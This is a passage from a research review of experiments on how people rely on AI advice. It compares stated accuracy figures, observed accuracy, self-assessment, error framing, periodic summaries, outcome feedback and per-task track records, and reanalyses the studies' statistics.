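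*Too Sure for Our Own Good* describes an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI system whose confidence scores were either well calibrated or not. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 20%. The two experiments differ in task and design, but together they suggest that a confidence score helps when it distinguishes good answers from bad ones and does little when it only makes the whole system seem more confident.

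### Is it a mistake to trust 20 cases?

Rechkemmer and Yin call people's heavy reliance on observed accuracy potentially irrational, because that accuracy came from only 20 cases. Yin and colleagues similarly worry that people will abandon an accurate model after an unlucky start, and they want designers to show how uncertain an accuracy figure is when it comes from a few cases.

Luck is a poor explanation, however, for contradictions as large as those in these experiments. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 11 or fewer out of 20 cases right about once in 17,000 attempts. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 19 or more right about once in 1,900. Someone who reads 90% and then sees 55% should conclude that her cases differ from the test cases or that someone made an error. Either way, she has good reason to put most of the weight on her own results, which in the pooling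 calculation means counting the vendor's tests as very few cases.

A sensible user would discount the vendor's figure steeply when it is far from the accuracy they see, and only a little when the gap is small, like the recruiter's. We don't know whether people do this. Testing only two levels of each figure is not enough to show whether people weigh the gap against the number of cases or just go by the most recent figure.

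Rechkemmer and Yin chose the first 20 cases so that the models would score either 55% or 95%, but in the second half every model was right 80% of the time. As a forecast, the observed accuracy of 55% was therefore 25 points too low and the observed 95% was 15 points too high, while the stated 90% was only 10 points too high. The people who saw 55% had no way of knowing this. Their own average score had been about 54%, so on the information they had, it hardly mattered whether they followed the model.

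We can roughly estimate how much this reduced their accuracy. In the first half, a 5.5-point difference in switching gave a d of 0.17, which implies a standard deviation across individuals of about 32 points. If the standard deviation was the same in the second half, the d of 0.75 means that people who had seen 55% switched about 24 points less often, when they disagreed with the model, than people who had seen 95%. In the second half, participants' unaided accuracy was 63% and the model's was 80%, a gap of 17 points. Unless people were good at choosing which advice to reject, switching 24 points less often would reduce their accuracy by about four percentage points (0.17 × 0.24).

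A recruiter's first 20 applicants may be a poor guide to an AI system's accuracy, even if nobody picked them to mislead her. They might all come from one university job fair, or from a month when the firm was hiring only analysts. A summary of the system's accuracy on those applicants would be true and drawn from her own cases, and she would probably believe it over the vendor's figure.

### Other tasks

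Both sets of experiments used the same kind of speed dates and the same online marketplace, with little at stake. More recent work on other tasks is relevant to parts of the result, but not all of it supports them.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, had people estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system. People relied more on the system when its advice was accurate. But Tse, Hanaki and Mao, in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, found that people with little experience of forecasting stock prices relied about equally on algorithms that performed well and badly. Perhaps newcomers can recognise an absurd prison sentence more easily than a poor stock forecast. If so, people who can't recognise poor advice won't rely more on a good algorithm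 unless someone tells them how accurate it is.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to offer strong support for experience over information. The researchers showed 15 images of skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each image came with an AI system's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. In the introduction, some participants saw no examples, others saw confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that blurring or rotating an image could change the result a great deal. The researchers also assigned each person to one of five sets of cases, and the system did better in some sets than in others.

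Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the system's actual performance. For trust in individual predictions, the set of cases people saw explained on average about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. The researchers conclude that the cases mattered more than what people had been told.

Much of that difference may come from the measure, though. If everyone gave every prediction a trust rating of 70%, whatever they saw, people whose package was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated and people whose package was 50% accurate would look badly calibrated. The package would then explain a lot of the variation in calibration even though nobody had noticed how accurate it was. The trust ratings themselves avoid this problem, and there the two effects were much closer in size. The package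 explained 6.4% of the variation in trust and the introduction a further 5.4%.

The experiment also didn't compare stated accuracy with observed accuracy. Ventura and colleagues told every group the system's overall accuracy but never revealed which predictions were correct, so participants could judge the cases only from the images and scores. The researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, just as people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned nothing useful from conversations without feedback. Because Ventura and colleagues collected ratings rather than decisions, we can't tell whether the small effects they found would have changed what anyone did about a suspicious mole.

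Researchers have hardly begun to compare the effects of stated and observed accuracy for chatbots. Jones and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on persuasion by language models and found none that had systematically varied the system's stated or observed accuracy.

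## Why does a stated figure often fail to produce the right amount of reliance?

People who read that a system is accurate usually follow it more, but seldom as much as the figure warrants. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) reports a hotel-review experiment with a model that was 87% accurate. Participants who saw the model's predictions without an accuracy figure scored 62%. Those who also saw the true figure scored 75%, still 12 points less than they would have scored by copying every prediction. A stated figure can also leave people too willing to follow a poor system.

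Researchers have proposed several explanations. People may take any figure as a sign of quality, whatever its size. They may not understand what the percentage means, or they may overrate their own judgment. They may also read "80% correct" without thinking much about the other 20%. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. For example, a clearer figure would help people who misunderstand the percentage, but not those who understand it and believe they can do better than the system.

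### Any figure as a recommendation

Half of the reviews in Lai and Tan's experiment were real ones from TripAdvisor, and online workers had made up the rest. Without help, participants were about as accurate at telling them apart as if they had guessed at random.

Lai and Tan told one group the model's true accuracy, 87%, and gave other groups a false figure of 70%, 60% or 50%. The model's predictions stayed the same. People generally followed the model a little less as the stated figure fell, but even those who read 50% followed it more, and scored significantly higher, than people who read no figure.

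Following a 50% accurate model would hardly have lowered these participants' accuracy, because they were more or less guessing too. It is puzzling that they followed it more than people who had read no figure did, because few people who know nothing about a model would assume it is less accurate than a coin flip.

Lai and Tan think that people find numbers hard to interpret and act on. But another of their results suggests that the number itself may hardly have mattered. Some participants saw the model's prediction and highlights on the ten words that had counted most in calculating it. Another group saw randomly chosen words highlighted instead, and they also followed the model significantly more than people who saw only its predictions. Perhaps any technical detail makes a model look as if experts built and tested it.

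Rewording the figure removed most of its effect. Participants who read that the model's accuracy was approximately 50%, "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", followed the model about 10% less than people who read only the percentage, and did not differ significantly from people who had read no figure. A count may make the failures easier to picture. However, Lai and Tan tried this wording only with the false figures of 50% and 60%, so we can't tell whether the count helped people understand the figure or merely discouraged them from following the model. Adding a count to the true figure of 87% would test this, because it should make people follow the model more if counts aid understanding and less if counts merely discourage them.

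A year later, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) found that telling people a model's accuracy didn't significantly improve their own accuracy or make them follow the model more. The study used the same reviews and gave 480 people different amounts of help. One group saw the model's predictions, colored highlights showing which answer each important word pointed to, and guidelines for spotting invented reviews. Another group saw all of this and was also told, correctly, that the model was about 86% accurate.

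The two results are compatible. In the earlier experiment, people saw the figure with only a prediction, so they had little else to judge the model by. In the later one, participants first trained on ten example reviews, seeing the correct answer and the model's prediction for each, and the model happened to be right about all ten. After that, people learn little from reading that the model is 86% accurate, and they might even be slightly disappointed. Lai and colleagues didn't try a low figure, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that even 50% can make a model seem good.

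The idea that people hear any figure as a recommendation can't be the whole explanation, because other experiments show that a stated figure can also lower reliance or leave it unchanged. In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, people who read that the system was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like people who had read nothing. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes studies by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept an AI system's advice after reading that it was 80% accurate than after reading nothing.

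### Understanding the percentage

If people have trouble with percentages, comparing the figure with something familiar should help. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loans. Participants first decided based on 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and could change their decision after seeing an AI system's recommendation.

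One group saw only the recommendation, and a second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the same figure with an analogy that compared the system's reliability to five-day weather forecasts, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the system. But the analogies made people's decisions worse. People who read one were right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who read only the figure and 54% for those who read neither.

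He and colleagues suspect that the analogies drew attention to the risk of error, so people preferred their own judgment. One participant remarked that even weather experts can't always be sure. If so, the participants shown analogies should have followed the system less than the others did, but there was no significant difference.

Participants also relied on the system for the wrong loans. It was right on seven of the ten loans, and the average participant agreed with it about 70% of the time but was right only 52% of the time. Participants therefore agreed with about 65% of its correct recommendations and nearly 80% of its wrong ones, so they evidently tended to misjudge the same loans as the system. They would have been right 70% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but no explanation of the overall figure could have shown them which three to reject.

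In a second experiment, 248 people worked with all three analogies in turn. They knew far less about French trains (1.7 on a six-point scale) than about weather forecasts (5.1), yet they relied on the system equally whichever analogy they read, so a familiar analogy worked no better than an obscure one. Since everybody saw analogies, the experiment can't show whether they are better or worse than none.

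These results are only weak evidence against the misunderstanding explanation, because the researchers asked people how well they felt they understood the system and never tested whether they understood the figure. Still, of the 57 participants who disliked their analogy, 14 said the percentage was clear enough by itself. People who rated themselves good with numbers also did no better than the rest, which suggests that arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle.

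The analogies were also unlikely to have much effect with a stated accuracy of 75%. Someone who already assumes a system is right about 70% of the time has no reason to change her behavior when she reads 75%, however well she understands the figure. The count in Lai and Tan's experiment was more likely to make a difference, because 50% is much worse than most people would expect.

### Overrating oneself

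He et al. concluded from the loan experiments that participants probably overestimated their own skill. The experiments didn't measure this, but it would explain the result. A person who thinks she judges 80% of loan applicants correctly has good reason to ignore a system that judges 75% of them correctly.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, measured people's opinions of their own performance. They gave 249 people two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions, with advice from an AI system that was right about four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly with the system's help. The 101 people who overestimated their first score had switched to the system's answer in 32% of disagreements. People who estimated their score correctly had switched in 53% of disagreements, and those who guessed too low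 had switched in 50%.

This may be because overconfidence makes people rely too little on AI, but causation could also run the other way. Refusing good advice lowers a person's score, which makes any given estimate of that score more likely to be too high. Suppose two people both think they got four questions right. One took the system's good advice twice and got four right, while the other refused it twice and got only two right. Only the second person counts as overconfident, although both gave the same estimate.

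He and colleagues gave about half the participants a tutorial between the two sets to see whether correcting people's opinions of themselves would help. It had four more questions, and the system was wrong about two of them. After answering each question, participants saw the correct answer and an explanation of any mistake they had made. The tutorial didn't state the system's accuracy. The table shows the results for people who had misjudged their first score.

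| | Overrated themselves, before | After | Underrated themselves, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Switched when they disagreed with the system | 31% | 36% | 47% | 48% |
| Accepted correct advice when first wrong | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The average gap between people's estimated and actual scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 people who had overrated themselves then did somewhat better, but none of the improvements in the table met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. The 37 people who had underrated themselves did much worse.

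He et al. suggest that this harm may have arisen because these people became overconfident after learning that they were better than they had thought, or because they lost faith in the system after seeing it fail. Either change should have made them follow the system less, but they switched to its answers as often as before. They accepted less of its good advice and more of its bad advice.

Luck could explain much of this. The average accuracy in the experiment was 57%, and someone who is normally right that often will get five or six questions out of six right about one time in five. If she guesses that she got four, she counts as underrating herself, and she will probably do worse on the next set with or without a tutorial. People who had bad luck the first time will probably do better. In the table, both groups' scores moved towards the average, as we would expect from luck alone. The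 improvement in self-assessment has a similar problem, because the researchers left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and those people's estimates could only have got worse.

Comparing these groups with similar people who didn't take the tutorial would help rule out luck, but He and colleagues didn't report that comparison. They compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second set. The harm to people who underrate themselves is therefore possible but not established. It is plausible because someone who underrates her own ability may defer to a better system for the wrong reason, and may stop deferring if she learns how good she is without learning how good the system is.

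Not everybody overrates themselves. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants estimated their final scores by choosing one of four broad ranges. About 40% chose a range that was too low and only 18% chose one that was too high, yet the participants' average score was still well below the model's.

### Successes or errors

People may react differently to a system described as right 80% of the time than to the same system described as wrong 20% of the time, an effect psychologists call attribute framing. In a 1988 study by Levin and colleagues, people thought a medical treatment was more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate.

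Earlier studies of automated systems disagree about whether it matters if a figure is stated as accuracy or as error. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that people used a detection aid differently when they read that it was 20% incorrect rather than 80% correct. Kim and Song found no difference between a 20% error rate and 80% accuracy.

In an earlier study, Vicente and Matute found that people could classify images well without help but still copied an AI system's obvious mistakes, and kept making them after the system was gone. They then ran three experiments with a similar task to test whether information about errors would prevent this. Participants judged from the proportion of dark and light cells in tissue images whether patients had a fictitious disease. In most groups, they classified 60 images with an AI system's recommendations and then 25 more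 by themselves. The system consistently made one kind of mistake, either reporting disease in healthy patients or missing it in sick ones.

In the first experiment, 64 people read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. People who read about the errors followed fewer wrong recommendations and picked up less of the system's bias than people who read about the accuracy. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced the bias that people picked up.

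A general reminder that AI makes mistakes also gave some protection, so people may not need a better-presented number. In the third experiment, such a warning again gave some protection, but people who had the system's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

Participants in these experiments were right to distrust the system because they could count the cells themselves. Someone judging hotel reviews can't check the answer that way, so if a warning made her follow an 87% accurate model less often, she would have to guess more often and her score would drop. Drawing attention to errors is therefore a sensible way to reduce reliance among people who can do the task themselves, but it doesn't help anyone work out how much to rely on the system.

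### Poor systems and good ones

The lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested how people respond when they learn the accuracy of good and bad AI systems at the same task. Its 545 participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants tried to pick the honest contestant in each of five transcripts. They then saw an AI system's picks and could replace their own picks with the system's.

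The system was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Half the participants learned this number before deciding whether to switch. The switching figures in the table are shares of all cases, including those where the participant and the system already agreed.

| System's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Score before and after advice, hidden | Score before and after advice, disclosed |
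|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 30%, then 25% | 25%, then 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 40%, then 38% | 42%, then 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 37%, then 48% | 36%, then 46% |

Disclosure helped people with the two less accurate systems. People who didn't know that their system was right only 20% of the time followed it often enough to lower their scores by about five points, while those who knew switched to its answers less often and lost almost nothing. The evidence is stronger for switching than for final scores, because both of these groups ended at 25%. The informed group had started lower, probably by chance, since nobody had yet seen any information about the system. With the 40% accurate system, informed participants finished with higher scores than uninformed ones.

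Disclosing the best system's accuracy changed nothing. The researchers attribute this to people's expectations. Participants who didn't know the system's accuracy typically guessed that it was right on three of the five transcripts, whichever system they had. They gave these estimates after deciding whether to switch, but 180 others who gave theirs beforehand had similar expectations.

Participants who knew that three of the best system's five picks were right could have guaranteed a score of 60% by accepting all five. They scored 46% instead. The researchers paid three dollars if a randomly chosen final answer was correct, so these participants earned about 40 cents less on average than they could have.

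Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this. Participants saw the figure as both a count and a percentage, in wording much like what had worked for Lai and Tan. The figure also described the five transcripts in front of them, so they had no reason to wonder whether it applied to their own cases, as they might with a vendor's test results. In this report's terms, it was a summary of observed accuracy, which participants received before making their final choices.

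Participants' overconfidence in their own ability is a better explanation. On average, they thought their picks had about a 60% chance of being right, when the true rate was about 35%. Someone who believes this has no reason to prefer the system, because it seems no better than her own judgment. The 60% figure may be slightly inflated. Participants earned money for reporting their confidence accurately, but the slider started at 50%, which could have pulled some answers upwards.

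### Which explanation fits best?

When people rely too little on a good system, it is most likely because they misjudge their own accuracy. This explanation fits the lie-detection results and those of Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, in which students trusted themselves about as much as a clearly better system. It also fits the increase in reliance after Yin and colleagues showed people their own score next to the model's. However, none of these experiments changed only people's opinions of themselves, and the tutorial experiment, which came closest, gave unclear results.

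People usually have to guess their own accuracy, so the explanation doesn't require them to be conceited. They may also compare themselves with the system separately for each case. In the lie-detection experiment, people were less likely to switch when they felt more confident about a particular pick. This could be why so many of Lai and Tan's participants underestimated their total scores but still overruled the model. A person may believe she got only half the reviews right but feel sure about the one she is reading.

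People's expectations of the system explain many of the cases in which a figure had no effect. The 60% and 70% figures in the speed-dating experiment and the 75% figure in the loan experiment were probably close to what people already assumed. Expectations could also explain why an 80% figure reduced reliance in Kim and Song's studies, if participants had expected the system to be nearly perfect. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask people what they expect before showing them the figure, and then vary how far the figure departs from it.

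Expectations can't explain why a stated accuracy of 50% increased reliance in Lai and Tan's experiment, since a figure that low should have disappointed people. The best explanation there is still that people who couldn't judge the predictions took the presence of a figure as an endorsement. Adding a count is an easy precaution against this, although it has worked in only one direction so far. The idea that people don't understand percentages has the least support, because the direct test of it found no benefit from a clearer explanation. However, that test used a figure that gave people little reason to change.

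This suggests that what people need to be told depends on the system. If a recruiter is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 85% of the time, rewording the vendor's claim that its model is 85% accurate is unlikely to make her use the model more. She needs to learn her own accuracy. If the model is right only 55% of the time and she expects much better, telling her that it gets 9 out of 20 applicants wrong could help even if she never learns her own accuracy.

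## Can periodic summaries stand in for seeing every outcome?

Suppose the personnel department's summary gives the recruiter her own score as well as the model's. The model was right about 28 of 40 applicants, and the opinions she recorded before seeing its answers were right about 24. She now knows that the model has done slightly better than she has, which is enough to decide whether to follow it in general.

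If she also counted her disagreements with the model, she can work out how often each of them was right when they disagreed. Suppose they disagreed on 16 applicants. On the other 24, they were right or wrong together, so the model's lead of four must come from the disagreements. Exactly one of them was right in each disagreement, so the model was right in ten and she was right in six.

She can't work out which six. If she had learned every outcome, she might have noticed that all six were about consultants, and that the model had been right in only two other disagreements about consultants. If the same pattern held for the next 40 applicants, she could be right about 32 of them by overruling the model on consultants and following it on everyone else, compared with 28 if she always followed it.

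A summary leaves out less when the score is extreme, because "40 out of 40" and "0 out of 40" reveal every outcome. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to tell a helpful adviser from an unhelpful one only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation, but "0 out of 4" would have given them the same information. But few real systems are always right or always wrong.

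### Agreement as a guide to accuracy

People who see no results tend to judge a model by how often it agrees with them, and Lu and Yin's first experiment shows that this can be misleading. In the experiment, 301 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. People in a pilot study had felt sure about the first 20 dates, but the majority had been wrong about six of them. This allowed Lu and Yin to design three models that were each right about 14 of the 20 dates but agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them.

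Participants then predicted ten more dates, which people found harder to judge. All three models gave the same advice on these dates. People whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answers more often than people whose model had agreed least (Cohen's d = 0.49). They followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 466 people worked on the same dates. After the first 20, they saw a screen giving the model's accuracy so far as either 50% or 80%. Each model had also agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the dates. People shown 80% accuracy followed the model more than those shown 50% (d = 0.32 for switching), and the model's earlier agreement with them no longer had any overall effect. Seeing an accuracy figure once seems to have overridden the impression people had formed over 20 cases.

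The two experiments aren't quite comparable, however. Agreement rates for the most and least agreeable models differed by 60 percentage points in the first experiment but only 30 in the second. If the effect of agreement shrank in proportion, d would have been about 0.25, which an experiment of this size would miss about one time in four. Lu and Yin also had no group without the accuracy screen in the second experiment.

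Still, people who read that the model was 80% accurate followed it slightly less, not more, if it had agreed with them more often. That difference could be due to chance, but Lu and Yin offer a sensible explanation. The screen didn't show people their own scores, so someone who had often disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate may have concluded that she was bad at the task and relied on the model more.

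She would have had good reason to. Suppose a model is right about 16 of 20 dates and disagrees with her on ten. At best, she was right about the ten dates they agreed on and the four the model got wrong, for a total of 14. If the model disagrees with her on only four dates, she was right about at least 12 and possibly all 20. Few people would do this arithmetic, but many would probably conclude that if an accurate model often disagrees with them, they are often wrong.

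People's opinions of the model changed less than their behavior did. Those who read that the model was 80% accurate still rated the more agreeable model as more competent, reliable and understandable, even though they didn't follow it more.

Lu and Yin think it is useful that an accuracy figure can override people's agreement with a model, because people otherwise rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them. But they warn that people who go only by the figure may give too much weight to a small number of cases, and may ignore what they could learn from agreeing or disagreeing with the model.

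Suppose the recruiter reads that the model was right about 32 of 40 applicants. She felt sure about 20 of them, and the model disagreed with her on eight of those. If she was right about 19 of the 20, the model was wrong in at least seven of the eight disagreements. It made only eight errors in total, so it made at most one on the applicants she was unsure about. She can locate nearly all of its errors without seeing any outcomes, and she should follow the model only when she is unsure.

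This works only if her confidence is justified. If she was wrong about six of the 20, as most people were in Lu and Yin's pilot study, she could conclude only that the model was wrong in at least two of the eight disagreements. But some people's judgment is evidently good enough. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants trusted accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, with or without feedback.

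People who feel unsure about most cases have less to judge a model by. In a third experiment without any accuracy figures, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt about the dates on which they agreed and disagreed with the model. People followed the model less after disagreeing with it on dates they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about the dates on which they agreed. Lu and Yin worry that people who think they lack expertise may therefore overlook clear signs of error. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other results, because they had to exclude about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable. If Lu and Yin are right, a summary should be especially useful to people who doubt their own expertise.

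### Learning when to ask for help

In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which people should use an aid for some cases and ignore it for others. Participants watched dots on a screen and judged whether a group of them was drifting left or right while the others moved in different directions. In the easy images, at least a fifth of the dots drifted together, and people were right about 95% of the time. In the hard images, only 1% or 2% drifted together, and people were right about 52% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

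Participants also had an aid that was 70% accurate on both kinds of image, and the researchers told them so. With equal numbers of each kind, a person would score about 73.5% without the aid, 70% by always following it and 82.5% by following it only on hard images.

In Liang and colleagues' first two experiments, which used dots or mammograms, the aid's answer appeared automatically on some images. Participants overruled its mistakes on easy images and did better with it on hard ones, but they still scored only about 60% on the hard images where it appeared. Group averages resembled probability matching, but the researchers did not find this pattern in individual participants.

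In the next experiment, 162 students had to press a key and wait a second to see the aid's answer. Half had trained only on easy images, and the other half had also trained on 80 hard ones. During training, all the students saw whether each answer was right and then a summary of their accuracy. In the main part of the experiment, they no longer saw individual results, but after every 80 images half of the students received a summary of their accuracy on easy and hard images and the number of times they had asked for the aid.

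The summaries had no overall effect on how often people asked for the aid, but training on hard images did affect this, as the table shows. The table also includes a later experiment with 65 students, who all trained on both kinds of image and received fuller summaries.

| Training and information | Asked for the aid on hard images | Asked for the aid on easy images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on easy images only | 30% | 8% |
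| Trained on easy and hard images | 40% | 8% |
| Later experiment, summaries included the aid's accuracy | 47% | 11% |
| Later experiment, same summaries plus a hint | 56% | 17% |

These results don't show that practice teaches people when to use an aid and summaries don't, because the training on hard images also ended with a summary. The experiment can't separate the effect of that summary from the effect of seeing 80 individual results. Students may have needed only to read once that they had scored about 53% on hard images, since they learned soon afterward that the aid scored 70%.

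Later summaries may have discouraged some people from using the aid. Among students who had trained only on easy images, those who received summaries asked for the aid on 15% of all images, while those who received none asked for it on 24%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the students who received summaries used them to follow their own progress on the hard images and hoped to improve with practice, and so paid less attention to how they compared with the aid.

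The summaries may have encouraged this because they seem to have counted answers that students reached with the aid's help. Someone who is right 52% of the time on hard images and follows a 70% accurate aid on 40% of them will score about 59%. The aid then looks 11 points more accurate than she is, when the real difference is 18 points. A summary meant to help people compare themselves with a system should score the judgments they made before seeing its advice.

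In the later experiment, Liang and colleagues showed students the aid's accuracy on easy and hard images next to their own. Everyone received these summaries, so we can't tell how much they helped. Students asked for the aid somewhat more often than in the previous experiment, but that could also be because they now earned a bonus for scoring above 65% on hard images in at least two of the six rounds.

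Half the students also received a hint that they could get 70% of the hard images right by using the aid on them. Each of their summaries showed how much better or worse they would have done by following the hint. They still asked for the aid on only 56% of hard images, and they scored about the same as the other students (65% compared with 63%). Among students who earned the bonus, those with the hint passed the 65% mark in more rounds (4.2 compared with 3.3), but the researchers made this comparison only after the main results showed no difference.

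So even people who know their own accuracy, the aid's accuracy and the best strategy may not follow that strategy consistently. Some students probably wanted to test the aid for themselves, which would explain why they also asked for it on easy images, where they already knew the answer. They asked for the aid on hard images more often as the experiment went on, so a longer experiment might have shown more benefit.

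### Running totals and charts

Some displays keep a running total of results. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people run an imaginary bread store. Each day, participants decided how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. For 30 days, an AI system recommended an order after they had made their own estimate. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others.

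In this kind of work, individual outcomes can be misleading. Even the best order for a bakery will leave many loaves unsold on a quiet day, and a poor order will sometimes turn out well. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a month, so total profit is a better guide than any one day's result. Altintas and colleagues suspect that many participants instead judged the system by how well it predicted the next day's demand, which wasn't its purpose.

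One group of 127 people saw the system's total profit so far next to their own. By the end, they trusted the system more (4.84 on a seven-point scale) than a group of 95 who had received its recommendations without this comparison (4.09). But they followed its recommendations only slightly more often (48% of the time against 45%), a difference chance could easily produce. More than nine in ten participants in the whole experiment earned less than the system, so most had good reason to follow it more.

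Even the difference in trust is uncertain, because the people who saw the profits joined the study four months after everyone else and may have differed in other ways. A difference of about 0.7 points did remain after the researchers adjusted for initial trust in AI. Participants could also see how each day had turned out, so the experiment tested what a running total adds to outcome feedback, not whether a total can replace that feedback.

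A running total has two other weaknesses. People's own profits include the benefit of any recommendations they followed, so the more they follow the system, the smaller its lead over them becomes. A total also responds slowly to change. If a model is right about 90 of the recruiter's first 100 applicants and only 10 of the next 20, its overall accuracy is still 83%, and she may not notice the drop.

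Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a chart that compared an AI system's past performance with the user's own. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about choosing meals to manage diabetes. Participants answered each question first alone, then after seeing the AI system's choice, and finally with one of six kinds of additional help, such as an explanation, the system's confidence or the chart.

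The researchers measured how much more often people followed the system when it was right than when it was wrong. The chart didn't increase this difference, which fell slightly but not significantly. Showing the system's confidence in each answer did increase it.

We should expect this of any overall figure. The measure is also a poor test of whether the chart was useful. Across all six groups, the system was right about 78% of the time and people working alone about 65% of the time, so most people would have done better by always following the system. But someone who always follows a system does so at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, so a chart that persuaded everyone to do this would appear to have failed on this measure.

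The chart's effect on accuracy, which is a fairer test, was unclear. The paper's abstract lists the chart among the kinds of help that significantly improved accuracy, but the reported p-value is 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 18 people used the chart, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The effect on trust is also unclear. The results table shows a significant fall, from 5.1 to 4.3 out of 7, among people who used the chart, but the text reports that fall for people whom the system asked questions to make them think. One participant said the chart gave them "a visual 'faith' in the AI".

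### Would seeing every outcome be better?

People who learn the outcome of every case have information that a summary leaves out, but they don't necessarily use it well. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) had 1,511 people estimate the chance that couples would want another date after speed dating. Participants made each estimate alone, then revised it after seeing an AI system's prediction. Some learned the actual outcome after each revised estimate.

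The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved toward the system's prediction. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 70% and moves to 55% has gone half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5 on the advice. A weight above 1 means the person went beyond the prediction, and a weight below 0 means they moved away from it.

Outcome feedback led people to give the advice more weight on average, but it improved their accuracy only modestly. With feedback, people went beyond the system's prediction in 21.3% of cases, compared with 8.5% without it, and moved away from the prediction in 6.6% of cases, compared with 3.2%.

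An earlier version of the analysis shows more clearly why people gained so little. Among those who received no explanations of the system's predictions, the advice led to a better estimate in 57% of cases both with and without outcome feedback. It led to a worse one in 23% of cases with feedback and 21% without. People who received feedback improved more when the advice helped, but they also made bigger mistakes when it made their estimates worse. They had apparently learned to pay more attention to the system, but not when to ignore it.

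If so, a summary might have helped them about as much. In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, people also followed the model more after a single summary screen. However, the ten scored cases in Ahn and colleagues' experiments gave people little chance to find a pattern in the system's errors, and there may have been no simple pattern to find. Lu and Yin cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which feedback on each case helped people understand when a model was likely to be wrong. The recruiter would miss more by seeing only summaries if the model's errors mostly involved consultants than if they were random.

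Seeing every outcome can also make people overreact. Ahn and colleagues' participants gave the system's next prediction less weight after following it had made an estimate worse, and their next estimate tended to be less accurate. Liang and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, who gave people a rule that was 70% accurate at identifying honors students from their grades. Most people would have done better by always using the rule, but they departed from it more often when they got feedback as they worked. People who see a rule fail may start looking for exceptions, even if the failures are random, whereas a summary such as "14 out of 20" gives them no particular failure to explain.

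None of these experiments compared people who saw summaries with people who saw the outcome of every case, and none varied how often the summaries came. Such experiments on AI advice appear to be rare. A useful one would include a system with a recognizable weakness and another whose errors were random. We would expect people who saw every outcome to do better than people who saw only summaries with the first system, but not with the second.

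Until someone tests this, simple probability offers a rough guide to how often to send summaries. A model that is right 80% of the time will get three or fewer right in about a quarter of all batches of five. A recruiter who is right 70% of the time and looks only at the latest batch would often abandon a model that is better than she is. With batches of 20, the model would score 60% or less only about 3% of the time, and with batches of 80, almost never. But 80 interviews might take her half a year, and if the model suited her applicants badly, she would be following poor advice all that time. A summary every 20 applicants, shown with the running total, would be a reasonable compromise.

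## Does a track record for each task or type of case work better than one overall figure?

Suppose a recruiter sees equal numbers of applicants for analyst and consultant jobs, and a model judges 95% of the analyst applicants and 55% of the consultant applicants correctly. The model's overall accuracy is then 75%. If the recruiter is right 70% of the time for both jobs and knows only the model's overall accuracy, she should always follow the model, which makes her right 75% of the time. If she knows its accuracy for each job, she can follow it for analysts and use her own judgment for consultants, which raises her accuracy to 82.5%.

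The breakdown helps the recruiter because her own accuracy lies between the model's two figures. A recruiter who is right 50% of the time should follow the model for every candidate, whether she sees one figure or two. A record by type of case is therefore useful only if it would change how somebody handles at least one type.

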